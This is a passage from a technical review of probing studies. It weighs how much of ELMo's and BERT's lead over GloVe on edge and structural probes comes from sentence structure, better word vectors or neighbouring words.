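The gaps between probe scores are far larger than the improvements that ELMo brought to complete language-analysis systems. Peters and colleagues added ELMo's vectors to strong existing systems and measured the change in F1:

| Task | Without ELMo | With ELMo | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity recognition | 90.2 | 92.2 | 2.1 |
| Semantic role labelling | 81.4 | 84.6 | 3.2 |
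| Coreference | 67.2 | 70.4 | 3.2 |

Peters and colleagues tested the named-entity recognition system on the same news reports that Liu and colleagues used for their probe, so the results can be compared directly. Replacing GloVe with ELMo raised the linear probe's score by 30 points, while adding ELMo to the full system raised its score by 2 points.

The complete system started from static word vectors, but it also had a character network for spelling, two LSTM layers trained on the task, and a final step that chose the labels for a whole sentence together. These parts let it derive much of the context from the sentence, and even without ELMo it scored 90.2, more than the linear probe's 82.9 with ELMo. The probe can't derive context, so its score depends far more on the vectors. The 30-point gap therefore overstates the practical value of contextual vectors several times over.

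Probe scores are an unreliable guide to performance in newer models too. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 Transformer models and found that the syntactic features extracted with probes did not predict how the models performed on targeted tests of English grammar.

### Differences that neither study controlled

GloVe and ELMo differ in so many ways that the gap can't be attributed to context alone. Tenney and colleagues warn that their encoders differ in architecture, training objective, and the amount and kind of training text. Liu and colleagues write that controlling for all the differences was outside the scope of their work.

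Vector length is the simplest of these differences. GloVe's vectors have 300 numbers and ELMo's have 1,024, and longer vectors make it easier for a probe to fit the labels, whatever the vectors contain. A linear probe on vectors of length d can fit any assignment of two labels to d + 1 words, provided the vectors are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). That is 301 words for GloVe and 1,025 for ELMo. On word pairs, Liu and colleagues' probe receives both vectors and their product, so it has 900 weights per label with GloVe and 3,072 with ELMo. Tenney and colleagues reduced all vectors to 256 numbers before the later steps, but the reduction was learned during training, from more than three times as many numbers with ELMo as with GloVe.

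Making static vectors longer can't raise the limit on how well they can perform. ELMo's longer vectors are therefore a more plausible explanation for part of the gap on names, where most items are unambiguous, than for the gap on core roles.

GloVe, however, stores about seven times as many numbers as ELMo. Stanford NLP lists 2.2 million entries for the GloVe version that both studies used, which makes 660 million numbers at 300 per word. ELMo has 93.6 million parameters, according to *Analyzing the Generalizability of Deep Contextualized Language Representations For Text Classification* (2023). But a probe on GloVe uses only the vectors for the words in its spans.

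The amount of training text also favours GloVe, with 840 billion tokens against a little under a billion for ELMo. In a more extreme comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a network with ELMo's architecture on the Penn Treebank alone, which has about a million words. Its best layer averaged 66.5 over nine tasks, compared with 60.6 for GloVe and 79.1 for the standard ELMo. That was layer 0, which doesn't use neighbouring words, so its lead over GloVe had nothing to do with context. But the result does show that GloVe's far larger training set did not make up for its other disadvantages.

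GloVe and ELMo also learned from different kinds of text: GloVe from web pages and ELMo mainly from news. The tests draw on both. Tenney and colleagues checked the effect of genre on GPT, an early OpenAI language model originally trained on books. When they retrained it on ELMo's news text, its average score rose by only 0.15 points. Neither team ran such a check on GloVe, and an exact one would be difficult because, as Carlson and colleagues note, the 2014 release lacks careful documentation of which data versions its makers used and how they prepared the text.

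Tokenisation, the splitting of text into words and word pieces, can also put GloVe at a disadvantage. The annotated corpora split *don't* into *do* and *n't*. For CoVe, and so presumably for the GloVe vectors inside it, Tenney and colleagues split the text again with a tool called Moses, which turns *n't* into *n* and *'t*. GloVe looks up each piece separately, and its vector for *n* reflects every other use of that letter. This may lower GloVe's score on negation, one of the non-core roles, for reasons unrelated to sentence structure.

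Liu and colleagues avoided the problem because their published code, *contextual-repr-analysis*, requires one vector for each token in the corpus's own tokenisation, whichever model supplies the vectors. Even so, the gap for arc labels on web text is about the same in both studies, so tokenisation probably matters little there. Capitalisation, which helps identify names, is not a problem either, because GloVe and ELMo both distinguish capital from lowercase letters.

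Comparing GloVe with CoVe partly isolates the effect of context. Each CoVe vector consists of the word's 300 GloVe numbers plus 600 from the translation encoder, which processes the whole sentence. The comparison therefore keeps the word vectors the same and adds context, although it also triples the vector's length. In Tenney and colleagues' results, CoVe outscored GloVe by 25.4 points on constituents, 20.7 on semantic roles, 8.6 on arc labels, 6.3 on the main coreference set and only 1.9 on named entities.

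Adding vectors from an encoder that processes the sentence closes two thirds of the gap between GloVe and ELMo on semantic roles, even when that encoder scores well below ELMo. On named entities, it closes only about a quarter of the gap. Much of ELMo's lead on named entities must therefore come from something other than context, and its lexical layer alone scores 92.0 on them, compared with 88.4 for GloVe.

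## The view that pretraining writes sentence structure into word vectors

The researchers who first measured ELMo's lead mostly credited its training. In their view, an encoder that learns to predict words also learns how sentences are built, and its vector for each word comes to contain information about that word's place in the sentence. Peters, Neumann and colleagues, who made ELMo, stated this view early. In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018), they compared three kinds of encoder and concluded that such models are "learning much more about the structure of language than previously appreciated".

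The argument from edge probing is by elimination. Tenney and colleagues gave the probe only the vectors inside the spans. If it gets cases like "Mary pushed John" right more often than the words alone allow, those vectors must contain information about the rest of the sentence. The probe had no access to the rest of the sentence, and the encoder was trained without grammatical labels. The remaining explanation is the encoder's training on word prediction, unless an untrained network of the same design would do as well.

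Predicting words could plausibly teach a network some grammar. Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example of a story beginning "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The chef will probably stock up and go back to the restaurant. But the opening also contains the words "the store was out of food", which suggest the chef will have to try another store. A network that links *was* to *chef* rather than to *store* can better predict what comes next. Liu and colleagues accordingly describe the useful features in the vectors as by-products of training on another task.

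Their results also tie these features to the amount of training text. The first contextual layer averaged 65.9 in the ELMo they trained on the Penn Treebank alone and 79.1 in the standard ELMo, which was trained on more text. The lexical layer's average fell from 66.5 to 64.4 with the additional text. More text helped only the layers that use the rest of the sentence, which fits the view well.

The widest gap in favour of the view comes from a test of phrase structure. Peters and colleagues used a linear probe to classify every possible span in a sentence by whether it was a phrase and, if so, of what type. They then removed overlaps so that the chosen phrases formed a tree. F1 was near 80 for the best layer of each encoder and 18.1 for GloVe. GloVe did so badly because the probe's input came from the first and last words of the span. In "I know the dog chased the cat", the noun phrase "the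 cat" and the clause "the dog chased the cat" both begin with *the* and end with *cat*, so a probe on static vectors gets the same input for both.

### The structural probe

Edge probing tests one link at a time, so it can't show whether the vectors of a sentence fit together into a complete parse tree, the network of syntactic arcs that joins all the words. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested that stricter claim by comparing distances between vectors with distances in the tree.

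The distance between two words in the tree is the number of arcs on the path between them. In "I know the dog chased the cat", *dog* and *chased* are 1 apart, *dog* and *cat* are 2 apart, and the two occurrences of *the* are 4 apart, on a path through *dog*, *chased* and *cat*.

Raw distances between contextual vectors wouldn't match these numbers, because the vectors also reflect meaning, spelling and much else. The probe therefore first multiplies each vector by a matrix B, which turns it into a new list of k numbers. Each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. The predicted tree distance between words i and j is the squared distance between their new vectors:

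d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the encoder's vectors and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Training looks for the B that minimises

Σₛ (1/nₛ²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | dₜ(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

over a set of parsed sentences. Here dₜ is the true tree distance and nₛ is the number of words in sentence s. Dividing by nₛ² keeps long sentences, which have more pairs of words, from dominating. The probe learns nothing except B, and the same B has to work for every sentence.

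Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked much better than plain ones but left the reason open. A possible reason is geometric. In the example, *know*, *dog* and *cat* are all neighbours of *chased* in the tree, so each is at distance 1 from *chased* and 2 from the other two. With plain distances, any two of them would have to lie on opposite sides of *chased*, which is impossible for three points. With squared distances, the directions from *chased* to each of them only have to be perpendicular, since Pythagoras's theorem then gives 1 + 1 = 2. If every arc has its own perpendicular direction, squared distances reproduce any tree exactly.

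Static vectors can't have this geometry. The two occurrences of *the* share one vector, so the distance between them is 0 under every B, although they are 4 apart in the tree. They are also equally far from *dog*, but the correct distances are 1 and 3.

To turn predicted distances into a tree, Hewitt and Manning computed the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. The score is the percentage of the correct links that this tree contains, ignoring direction and labels.

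A second probe gives the direction of each arc. It learns a matrix B for which ‖Bhᵢ‖² approximates a word's depth, the number of arcs from the word to the root of the tree. In the example, *know* has depth 0, *chased* has depth 1, *dog* has depth 2, and the *the* that depends on *dog* has depth 3. When two words are linked, the deeper one depends on the other. The word with the smallest predicted depth is the predicted root.

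On the Penn Treebank, the two probes gave these results for the best-performing layers and for ELMo's lexical layer:

| Vectors | Links recovered (%) | Root identified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 0 | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT, 24 layers | 82.5 | 89.4 |

Hewitt and Manning didn't test GloVe, but they did test ELMo's layer 0, which is also static. It does far worse at recovering links than a chain that joins each word to the next. The chain scores 48.9 because nearly half the links in this text are between adjacent words. Layer 0 does better at finding the root, presumably because some words, such as past-tense verbs, are likely roots in any sentence.

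ELMo's layer 1 scores 50 points above layer 0, but a network of the same size with random weights reached 59.8, so by this comparison training explains at most 17 of those points. Hewitt and Manning still concluded that "entire syntax trees are embedded implicitly in deep models' vector geometry". The trees also take up few of the vectors' dimensions, since raising k above 64 or 128 brought no further improvement, although the vectors of ELMo and the larger BERT have 1,024 dimensions.

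A deeper probe would almost certainly recover more links, as Hewitt and Manning acknowledge. They kept theirs simple so that success would support a specific claim about the vectors. But a failure would mean little, because a probe can detect only what the model encodes in a form that the probe can extract.

### Where the trees break down

A probe that averages 77 or 82 per cent can still make systematic errors. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in probes of BERT and two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They trained structural probes on ordinary web text, then tested them on artificial sentences that varied one property at a time.

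Distance had the largest effect on the probes' accuracy. When adverbs separated the subject from its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject–verb link by 40 percentage points. The probes also did badly on sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", where a noun other than the subject stands next to the verb. For links very deep in the tree, they did no better than raw distances between the vectors.

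These results suggest that the probes rely partly on the rule of thumb that neighbouring words are usually linked. But that rule doesn't fully explain the trees they recovered. On ordinary text, the probes still identified links far more accurately than the baselines, and their accuracy depended little on how predictable the linked words were in context. If the vectors recorded only which words usually go together, surprising words should have caused more errors.

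Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, broke the score down by type of arc. The probe did best on fixed, local patterns such as the link between a passive verb and its auxiliary. It did worst on links between clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven", where the arc runs from *burned* to *forgot*. In the Penn Treebank, nine tenths of passive auxiliaries lie within two words of the verb, while nine tenths of links between clauses of this kind fall within 17 words.

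Vigneaux and colleagues identified three factors that together account for 74 per cent of the variation in how easily different types of arc can be recovered. Two are the average and the spread of the distances, which explain much of the variation. The third is the variety of the heads. Arcs whose heads are similar words are easier to recover than arcs whose heads differ widely in meaning, even when the distances are the same. They see this effect as a limit on abstraction, because a grammatical relation should be the same whatever words it joins.

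They also found that newer and larger models don't produce more accurate trees by this measure. The 12-layer BERT from 2018 did best of the five models they compared, 3 points ahead of GPT-J, which has more than fifty times as many parameters. GPT-J's vectors can't use later words, which may put it at a disadvantage, but BERT also beat two newer encoders that use both earlier and later words.

### Larger gains for syntax than for meaning

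If pretraining adds sentence structure, it need not add all kinds equally. Tenney and colleagues' comparisons of each encoder with its own lexical layer show where the gains are largest. The figures for ELMo and for the 24-layer BERT, in F1 points, are:

| Task | ELMo's gain | BERT's gain | BERT's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation classification | 22.1 | 26.2 | 82.4 |
| Core roles | 19.0 | 18.3 | 94.6 |
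| Constituents | 15.4 | 18.0 | 87.0 |
| Arc classification | 13.6 | 15.2 | 95.4 |
| Non-core roles | 8.8 | 10.0 | 86.9 |
| Coreference, main set | 8.7 | 15.7 | 91.4 |
| Proto-roles, newspaper text | 4.7 | 6.2 | 85.8 |
| Named entities | 3.5 | 4.7 | 96.5 |
| Proto-roles, web text | 1.0 | 2.5 | 84.1 |
| Coreference, hard set | −0.8 | 8.4 | 61.4 |

Apart from relation classification, ELMo's largest gains are on tasks that depend closely on grammar. Tenney and colleagues counted core roles among these tasks and concluded that contextual vectors "encode syntax more so than higher-level semantics".

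Proto-roles provide the clearest comparison. A proto-role is a property of a participant in an event, such as whether Mary is aware of what she is doing when she pushes John. The probe receives a verb and its argument in both the semantic role and proto-role tasks, but the answer for proto-roles depends more on meaning than on grammar. ELMo gains 19 points on core semantic roles and at most 5 on proto-roles.

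The contrast mostly remains after correcting for how well each lexical layer already performed. Context removes 72 per cent of the lexical layer's errors on core roles, 69 per cent on arc labels and 50 per cent on constituents. It removes about 35 per cent on non-core roles and the main coreference set, and only 24 and 6 per cent on the two proto-role sets.

Relation classification is a less clear exception than it looks. Its designers meant it to require reasoning about meaning, but a key word outside the spans, such as *caused* in the earlier example of the burst, is often enough to suggest the answer. Tenney and colleagues gave the lexical probe a bag of words, which lists the words in the sentence without their order, and this extra input alone recovered more than 70 per cent of ELMo's gain. The vectors for *burst* and *pressure* must therefore contain something from outside the spans,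 but most of what helps here is the presence of a key word rather than any structure. This weakens the argument by elimination a little, because information about the rest of the sentence is not always information about its structure.

Coreference fits the contrast less well. ELMo's gain was modest in this test, and Liu and colleagues found almost no advantage over GloVe with a linear probe. Yet Peters and colleagues could find what a pronoun refers to without training a probe. They took 904 sentences that contained a pronoun and an earlier noun phrase with the same referent. They subtracted the average vector of the phrase around the pronoun from the pronoun's own vector, to remove the influence of local syntax. Then they chose the preceding noun with the most similar vector, considering only nouns that matched the pronoun in number.

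This procedure was right 52 to 57 per cent of the time, depending on the encoder. Always choosing the nearest matching noun was right 41 per cent of the time, always choosing the first one 47 per cent, and a complete coreference system 64 per cent. Dropping the requirement to match in number lowered the encoders' accuracy by only 2 to 3 points but that of the simple rules by 12 to 14, so the vectors already largely reflected number. Nothing in this test was trained on labelled examples, so the result can't come from a probe that learned the task.

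The 24-layer version of BERT scored 91.4 on the main coreference set, 7.4 points above ELMo, and the 12-layer version scored 90.2. BERT's gain over its own lexical layer is 15.7 points, slightly more than its gain on arc labels. So ELMo and its contemporaries were weak on coreference, but not all pretrained models are. It's unclear from this comparison which change mattered, because BERT differs from ELMo in architecture and training task, and it also learned from continuous passages rather than shuffled sentences.

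On the hard coreference set, ELMo's loss of 0.8 points is well within the margin of error. BERT's 7.8-point lead over ELMo only just exceeds the margin of error, because BERT's score is uncertain by about 6 points. Proto-role scores hardly changed. Either the vectors contain little proto-role information or the labels are too uncertain for any probe to do much better.

The vectors can also lack syntactic detail. When Liu and colleagues used ELMo's vectors to predict the phrase three levels above a word, a linear probe scored 67.5 and an MLP scored 78.8. A probe about the same size as the MLP scored 85.0 because it contained an LSTM, which could combine vectors from across the sentence. Liu and colleagues concluded that ELMo's vectors don't capture all the information the task requires, since a network trained on the task could still add some from the surrounding words.

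### What newer models add

The claim that models learn syntax during pretraining has held up well since 2019. Graichen and colleagues found in their 2026 review that 85 per cent of 147 probing studies recovered syntactic information from Transformer models. Of 140 studies that examined the models' internal workings, 79 per cent reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. These rates may be inflated, because researchers publish positive results more readily than negative ones. The review also excludes LSTMs such as ELMo, and 58 per cent of its results concern BERT and its variants.

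Tests without a probe reduce the worry that the probe supplies the syntax. In BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs, a model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, for example "Many girls insulted themselves" over "Many girls insulted herself". Models averaged 72 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing, and the best models matched or beat people in 7 of 11 categories.

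These tests also reproduce the contrast between syntax and meaning. Median scores were above 85 per cent on every kind of agreement but below 75 per cent on several phenomena that involve meaning as well as form, such as the use of quantifiers. The success rates of probing studies show no such contrast, which Graichen and colleagues take as a further sign that successful probing is a poor measure of how good a model's syntactic representations are.

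The argument by elimination can also be tested directly, by taking the sentence away. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, did this with Klafka and Ettinger's five-word sentences, such as "The lawyer questioned the judge". They trained MLP probes to predict from one word's vector whether the subject was animate. In one condition BERT received the whole sentence, and in the other it received only the word whose vector the probe would use. Accuracy for the 12-layer BERT was as follows:

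| Word whose vector the probe receives | Whole sentence (%) | Word alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First *the* | 94.2 | 50.7 |
| Subject | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Verb | 96.6 | 51.9 |
| Second *the* | 94.4 | 50.7 |
| Object | 94.4 | 52.7 |

Without the sentence, only the subject itself is useful for this task. Comparing results with and without the sentence is much cleaner than comparing GloVe with ELMo, because the encoder, probe type and vector length stay the same. Removing the sentence lowers accuracy less when the property belongs to the probed word itself. Accuracy on whether a verb describes a lasting state fell from 91.7 to 83.0 per cent, so the probe can usually answer correctly from the verb alone.

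Feng and colleagues also changed which words a model can use. Llama normally computes a word's vector from that word and the ones before it, so in a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the vector for the first *the* contained almost no information about the subject, and accuracy was 54.7 per cent. After they let the model use words on both sides and trained it further to recover hidden words, accuracy rose to 97.6 per cent. But accuracy from the object's vector, at the other end of the sentence, fell from 94.3 to 76.6 per cent. Training the model further to give related sentences similar vectors raised accuracy at both positions to about 99 per cent.

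The information a word's vector contains about its neighbours therefore depends on the model's training as well as on which words the model can use. This supports the first half of the view, that encoders put information about the sentence into the vectors of single words. It supports the second half, that this information is structural, less strongly. Animacy is a property of the noun, and the subject is always the second word in these sentences, so a probe can succeed if the encoder copies some of that noun's features to the other positions without marking the noun as the subject.

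## The view that word-level knowledge and neighbouring words explain most of the gap

ELMo could outscore GloVe without recording any sentence structure. Its vectors might describe each word better, or they might contain some information about the words on either side. Tenney and colleagues tested both possibilities by giving their probe ELMo's lexical layer, first alone and then with a few neighbouring words. By their figures, better word vectors and the two nearest words on each side can account for nearly nine tenths of the average gap.

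### The part that needs no context

The lexical layer computes a word's vector from its spelling alone, so its lead over GloVe can't come from the sentence. It averages 75.4 over ten tasks, compared with 69.1 for GloVe and 84.4 for full ELMo. A word on its own can therefore supply 6.3 of the 15.3 points, or 41 per cent. (The text of the paper gives the lead as 5.4 points, which doesn't match the scores in the table.) The share varies a good deal with the task:

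| Task | GloVe | ELMo's lexical layer | Full ELMo | Share of the gap closed without context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-roles, web text | 76.6 | 82.1 | 83.1 | 85 |
| Proto-roles, newspaper text | 73.7 | 80.1 | 84.8 | 58 |
| Named entities | 88.4 | 92.0 | 95.6 | 50 |
| Semantic roles, all | 59.7 | 74.1 | 90.1 | 47 |
| Constituents | 56.1 | 69.1 | 84.6 | 46 |
| Parts of speech | 85.7 | 90.4 | 96.7 | 43 |
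| Arc classification | 75.0 | 80.4 | 93.9 | 29 |
| Coreference, main set | 72.9 | 75.3 | 84.0 | 22 |
| Relation classification | 51.0 | 55.7 | 77.8 | 18 |

The tenth task is the hard coreference set, where the differences are within the margin of error.

GloVe and the lexical layer have the same maximum possible score, because for any static vector that maximum depends only on the words in the spans. GloVe scores 14 points below the lexical layer on semantic roles, so a better static vector could close that gap.

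Context could also supply some of the points that the lexical layer adds. On constituents, the lexical layer scores 13 points above GloVe, but CoVe, which keeps the GloVe vectors and adds information from the sentence, comes within 3 points of full ELMo. So about 10 of the 13 points are probably available from either source. For example, both the ending of *slowly* and the words around it mark it as an adverb. The 41 per cent is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how much of ELMo's advantage comes from its better word vectors.

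### Why the lexical layer beats GloVe

Tenney and colleagues suggest that ELMo handles word forms better, since its lexical layer's lead over GloVe is largest on constituents and semantic roles. An ending such as *-ed* or *-ly* narrows down a word's part of speech, which narrows down the type of phrase or role. Peters and colleagues compared three kinds of encoder and found that the lexical layer "focuses exclusively on word morphology" and captures little of the meaning that traditional word vectors contain. If so, word forms help more on these probes than word meanings do.

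Liu and colleagues trained an ELMo on the Penn Treebank alone, and its lexical layer also beat GloVe. This supports the same view, because the training text was too short for the model to learn much about the meanings of individual words but long enough for it to learn common endings.

Spelling also helps ELMo with unfamiliar names. GloVe has no useful vector for a surname missing from its table, but ELMo's character network can still detect the capital letter and a typical ending such as *-son*.

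But capital letters and spelling can't be the whole explanation. The version of BERT that Tenney and colleagues probed converts all text to lower case and looks up a vector for each word or piece of a word. Common words are single pieces, so BERT has no more information about the spelling of *walked* than GloVe. Yet the lexical layer of the 24-layer version averages 75.2, almost the same as ELMo's, and scores 91.8 on named entities. Like ELMo's lexical layer, it was the bottom layer of a network that learned to predict words.

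That kind of training can put a lot of grammatical information into a lookup table of word vectors. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) automatically sorted the static vectors from the input layer of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, into 200 clusters and inspected each one by hand. Some clusters contained only verbs or only adjectives, and others only words ending in *-ing*, *-ed* or *-ly*. Another 67 were clearly grouped by meaning, including clusters of first names, surnames, cities, countries and companies, which a probe for named entities could use directly. The study did not compare these vectors with GloVe's, which also group words by meaning.

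GloVe's ten-word window may also put it at a disadvantage. Wide windows tend to give similar vectors to words on the same topic, such as *judge* and *courtroom*, while narrow windows favour words that can replace each other in a sentence. Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, trained word2vec, another kind of static vector, with a window of five words on each side and then with a window of one. The narrower window raised the correlation with human ratings of verb similarity from 0.23 to 0.27, but slightly lowered it on a test of general relatedness. Labels such as subject or verb phrase depend more on grammar than on topic, so the wide window probably lowers GloVe's scores somewhat.

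### What the nearest words add

To measure the effect of nearby words, Tenney and colleagues replaced the first step of their probe with a convolution, a learned operation that slides along the sentence and combines each word's vector with those of its neighbours. With one neighbour on each side, the new vector for word i is

vᵢ = W [eᵢ₋₁ ; eᵢ ; eᵢ₊₁] + b

where the e's are vectors from ELMo's lexical layer, the semicolons join them end to end, and training on the task sets W and b. The rest of the probe is as before.

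Many of the cases where static vectors fail can be solved by adding information about neighbouring words to each vector. In "Mary pushed John", the vector for *Mary* then reflects *pushed* on its right, and the vector for *John* reflects *pushed* on its left. A probe can learn that the noun just before an active verb is usually ARG0. In "The dog chased the cat", the two occurrences of *the* have different vectors because different nouns follow them.

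With one neighbour on each side, the convolution closed 72 per cent of the gap between the lexical layer and full ELMo. With two, it closed 79 per cent. The 15.3 points between GloVe and ELMo then divide roughly as follows:

| Source | Points | Share of the gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Better static vectors | 6.3 | 41 |
| Nearest word on each side | 6.5 | 42 |
| Second-nearest word on each side | 0.6 | 4 |
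| Everything else, including distant words | 1.9 | 12 |

These are averages, and the last row varies greatly between tasks. On constituents, the wider convolution matched full ELMo. On arc labels, parts of speech and core roles, it achieved 80 to 90 per cent of full ELMo's gain over the lexical layer. For core roles, the 36-point gap therefore consists of about 17 points from better static vectors, 15 to 17 from nearby words and 2 to 4 from everything else. More of the gain remained unexplained on coreference, non-core roles and proto-roles.

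This complicates the contrast between syntax and meaning. ELMo's gains from context are largest on syntactic tasks, but a probe that uses only nearby words can achieve most of them. Its gains on coreference and non-core roles are smaller but, as Tenney and colleagues point out, come largely from more distant words.

Part of the convolution's gain comes from compensating for a weakness in the probe rather than from adding context. The convolution runs before attention pooling, so it can preserve word order that pooling would otherwise discard. This probably helps explain its success on constituents, where many spans are long.

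Adding a bag of words to the lexical probe also helps on named entities, recovering 20 to 50 per cent of the gain from context, depending on the encoder. A word like *game* or *inning* anywhere in the sentence makes it more likely that *Washington* refers to a team.

### Objections to the division

The convolution learns from the task's labels, while ELMo's layers were trained before the tasks were chosen. For core roles, the probe learns which neighbours matter from some 411,000 labelled examples. Its success shows that nearby words are enough to solve most cases, but ELMo may solve the same cases differently.

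A network that learns context for a specific task can raise scores even when its input vectors already contain context. When Liu and colleagues put a trainable two-layer LSTM and an MLP on top of ELMo's frozen vectors, the named-entity score rose from 82.9 to 90.1. A fairer comparison would therefore put the same convolution on top of both the lexical layer and full ELMo.

The lexical layer isn't a neutral baseline either, because it was trained together with the layers above it. Training used errors in predicting the next word to adjust the character network as well as the LSTMs above it, which may have made the network's vectors especially informative about grammar. Crediting the first 6.3 points to word-level knowledge hides the fact that this knowledge came from training on whole sentences. But wherever the knowledge came from, each word's vector is still the same in every sentence, so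 it can't contain anything about a particular one.

The best evidence that ELMo's advantage comes from more than nearby words is its performance on distant pairs. Tenney and colleagues plotted scores for arc labels against the number of words between a word and its head. Full ELMo lost only 7 points from adjacent words to pairs with eight words between them. The convolution scored highest on close pairs, and its score dropped quickly with distance. This is probably because it doesn't capture which of two distant words comes first, so a subject before the verb and an object after it can look alike.

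Most arcs are short, so a method that fails on long arcs can still have a good average score. The 12 per cent of the gap that word-level knowledge and neighbouring words don't explain therefore understates how much ELMo's vectors differ from a summary of nearby words.

However, ELMo's small loss applies only to labelling arcs. Diego-Simón and colleagues' structural probes also had to find the arcs, and they lost far more over shorter distances, even with newer models.

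### Neighbouring words inside ELMo's vectors

In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) proposed that a probe might succeed on ELMo's vectors only by detecting which words are nearby and learning the task from those words. They called this the context-only hypothesis and argued that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure in the vectors should first rule it out.

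To see whether the hypothesis was plausible, they trained probes to name a neighbouring word from the vector of a single word. Each probe had one hidden layer of 64 units and had to choose among 8,282 words after about 43,000 training examples. For ELMo, accuracy was as follows:

| Word to recover | Lexical layer (%) | Layer 1 (%) | Layer 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous word | 11.3 | 43.9 | 34.9 |
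| Next word | 12.1 | 43.7 | 33.7 |
| Two words away | 7.6 | 21.5 | 15.9 |
| Three words away | 5.6 | 12.8 | 10.1 |

The lexical layer's scores reflect common sequences, such as *of* followed by *the*. Layer 1 does far better, and Kunz and Kuhlmann consider its scores conservative, because guessing *push* for *pushed* counts as an error but would be almost as useful to a probe as the correct word. BERT's vectors are even more informative, with up to 62 per cent accuracy on the next word.

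Layer 1 is also ELMo's best layer for arc labels. A probe trained on about 5,000 arcs labelled 85.7 per cent correctly from layer 1, 82.6 per cent from layer 2 and 72.7 per cent from the lexical layer. The lexical layer has only 512 numbers per word in this test, half as many as the others. When Kunz and Kuhlmann repeated each lexical vector to make it equally long, accuracy rose only to 72.9 per cent. Layer 1's lead therefore did not come from the extra weights in its probe. Repeating a vector adds no information, however, so the test can't show how well a lexical vector with more information would do.

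They conclude that the usual baselines can't rule out the context-only hypothesis. Outperforming a lexical layer is weak evidence against it, because that layer contains no information about neighbouring words. An encoder with random weights is a stronger baseline, but it may preserve that information in a less usable form than a trained encoder does.

Their experiment shows that ELMo's vectors contain information about neighbouring words, but does not show that probes for syntax rely on it. The convolution partly tests the hypothesis. It receives the exact vectors of the two nearest words on each side, whereas those words can be identified from ELMo's vectors less than half the time. If only the identities of those words mattered, the convolution should do at least as well as ELMo everywhere. It does on constituents, but not on coreference or long arcs. In those cases, ELMo's vectors must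 carry information about more distant words, or something other than the words' identities.

### Static vectors in a network that reads the sentence

Complete systems can combine GloVe's vectors across the sentence, so their modest gains from ELMo fit the view that nearby words explain most of the gap. For example, when Peters and colleagues replaced GloVe with ELMo in a system that finds the phrases in a sentence, F1 rose only from 91.8 to 93.9.

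Arora, May and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Embeddings*, similarly compared GloVe, the 12-layer BERT and random vectors. They kept all the vectors frozen and trained a network on top for each task. On the news reports that Liu and colleagues used for named entities, GloVe scored 2.7 points below BERT's 94.8, and random vectors scored 9.1 points below it. BERT still did better than GloVe when it was trained on only a quarter of the labelled examples.

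They then split the test words at the median of several properties. The gap between GloVe and BERT was 5.9 points wider for words that had more distinct labels in the training data, such as *Washington*, and 6.7 points wider for longer names. Both results fit the limits of static vectors. The gap was slightly narrower for rare or unseen words, presumably because GloVe's own training data had included most of them.

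Other results from the same study count against the idea that nearby words are enough. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, BERT scored 51.7, GloVe 11.6 and random vectors 17.1, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. BERT beat GloVe even with 1/256 of the training data.

Arora and colleagues also tested the models on sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. On pairs that depend on who did what to whom or on which phrase modifies which, BERT scored 33 on the same scale, while GloVe and random vectors both scored 20. The three scores were much closer on pairs that test logic, word meaning or general knowledge. The networks on top of GloVe were LSTMs that processed whole sentences, so they had all the context they needed. They apparently lacked enough labelled text to learn the grammar, which BERT had already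 learned from unlabelled text.

### What static vectors hold in newer models

Researchers can also approach the question by removing the context from contextual vectors. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, ran BERT on many sentences containing a given word and averaged the word's vectors into one static vector. For both these and older static vectors, they measured how well the similarity between two words' vectors matched how similar people rated the words. On a set of 999 word pairs, the correlation was 0.37 for GloVe, 0.44 for word2vec and 0.52 for the best vectors from the 24-layer BERT.

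Part of BERT's advantage remains when the context is averaged out, which supports the idea that encoders capture more information about words. But this isn't true of every encoder: averaged GPT-2 vectors did worse than GloVe on one of the four test sets. Word similarity is also a different task from labelling roles or arcs. Edge probes on averaged ELMo vectors would measure the word-level part of the gap more directly.

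Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that the vectors for different occurrences of a word become less alike in the upper layers of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. As *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) recounts, static vectors explain less than 5 per cent of the variance in BERT's contextual vectors. These findings don't necessarily contradict this view, because much of the variation between a word's vectors could have nothing to do with the label.

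*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tests how much a probe of contextual vectors depends on information that static vectors also contain. Other researchers had trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the vectors that Llama-2 computes for their names. Barenholtz removed from these vectors everything that a linear map could predict from static ones. This removed at most a third of their variance, but the share of the variation in latitude and longitude that the probe could predict fell from 88 per cent to between 27 and 39 per cent. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions made almost no difference.

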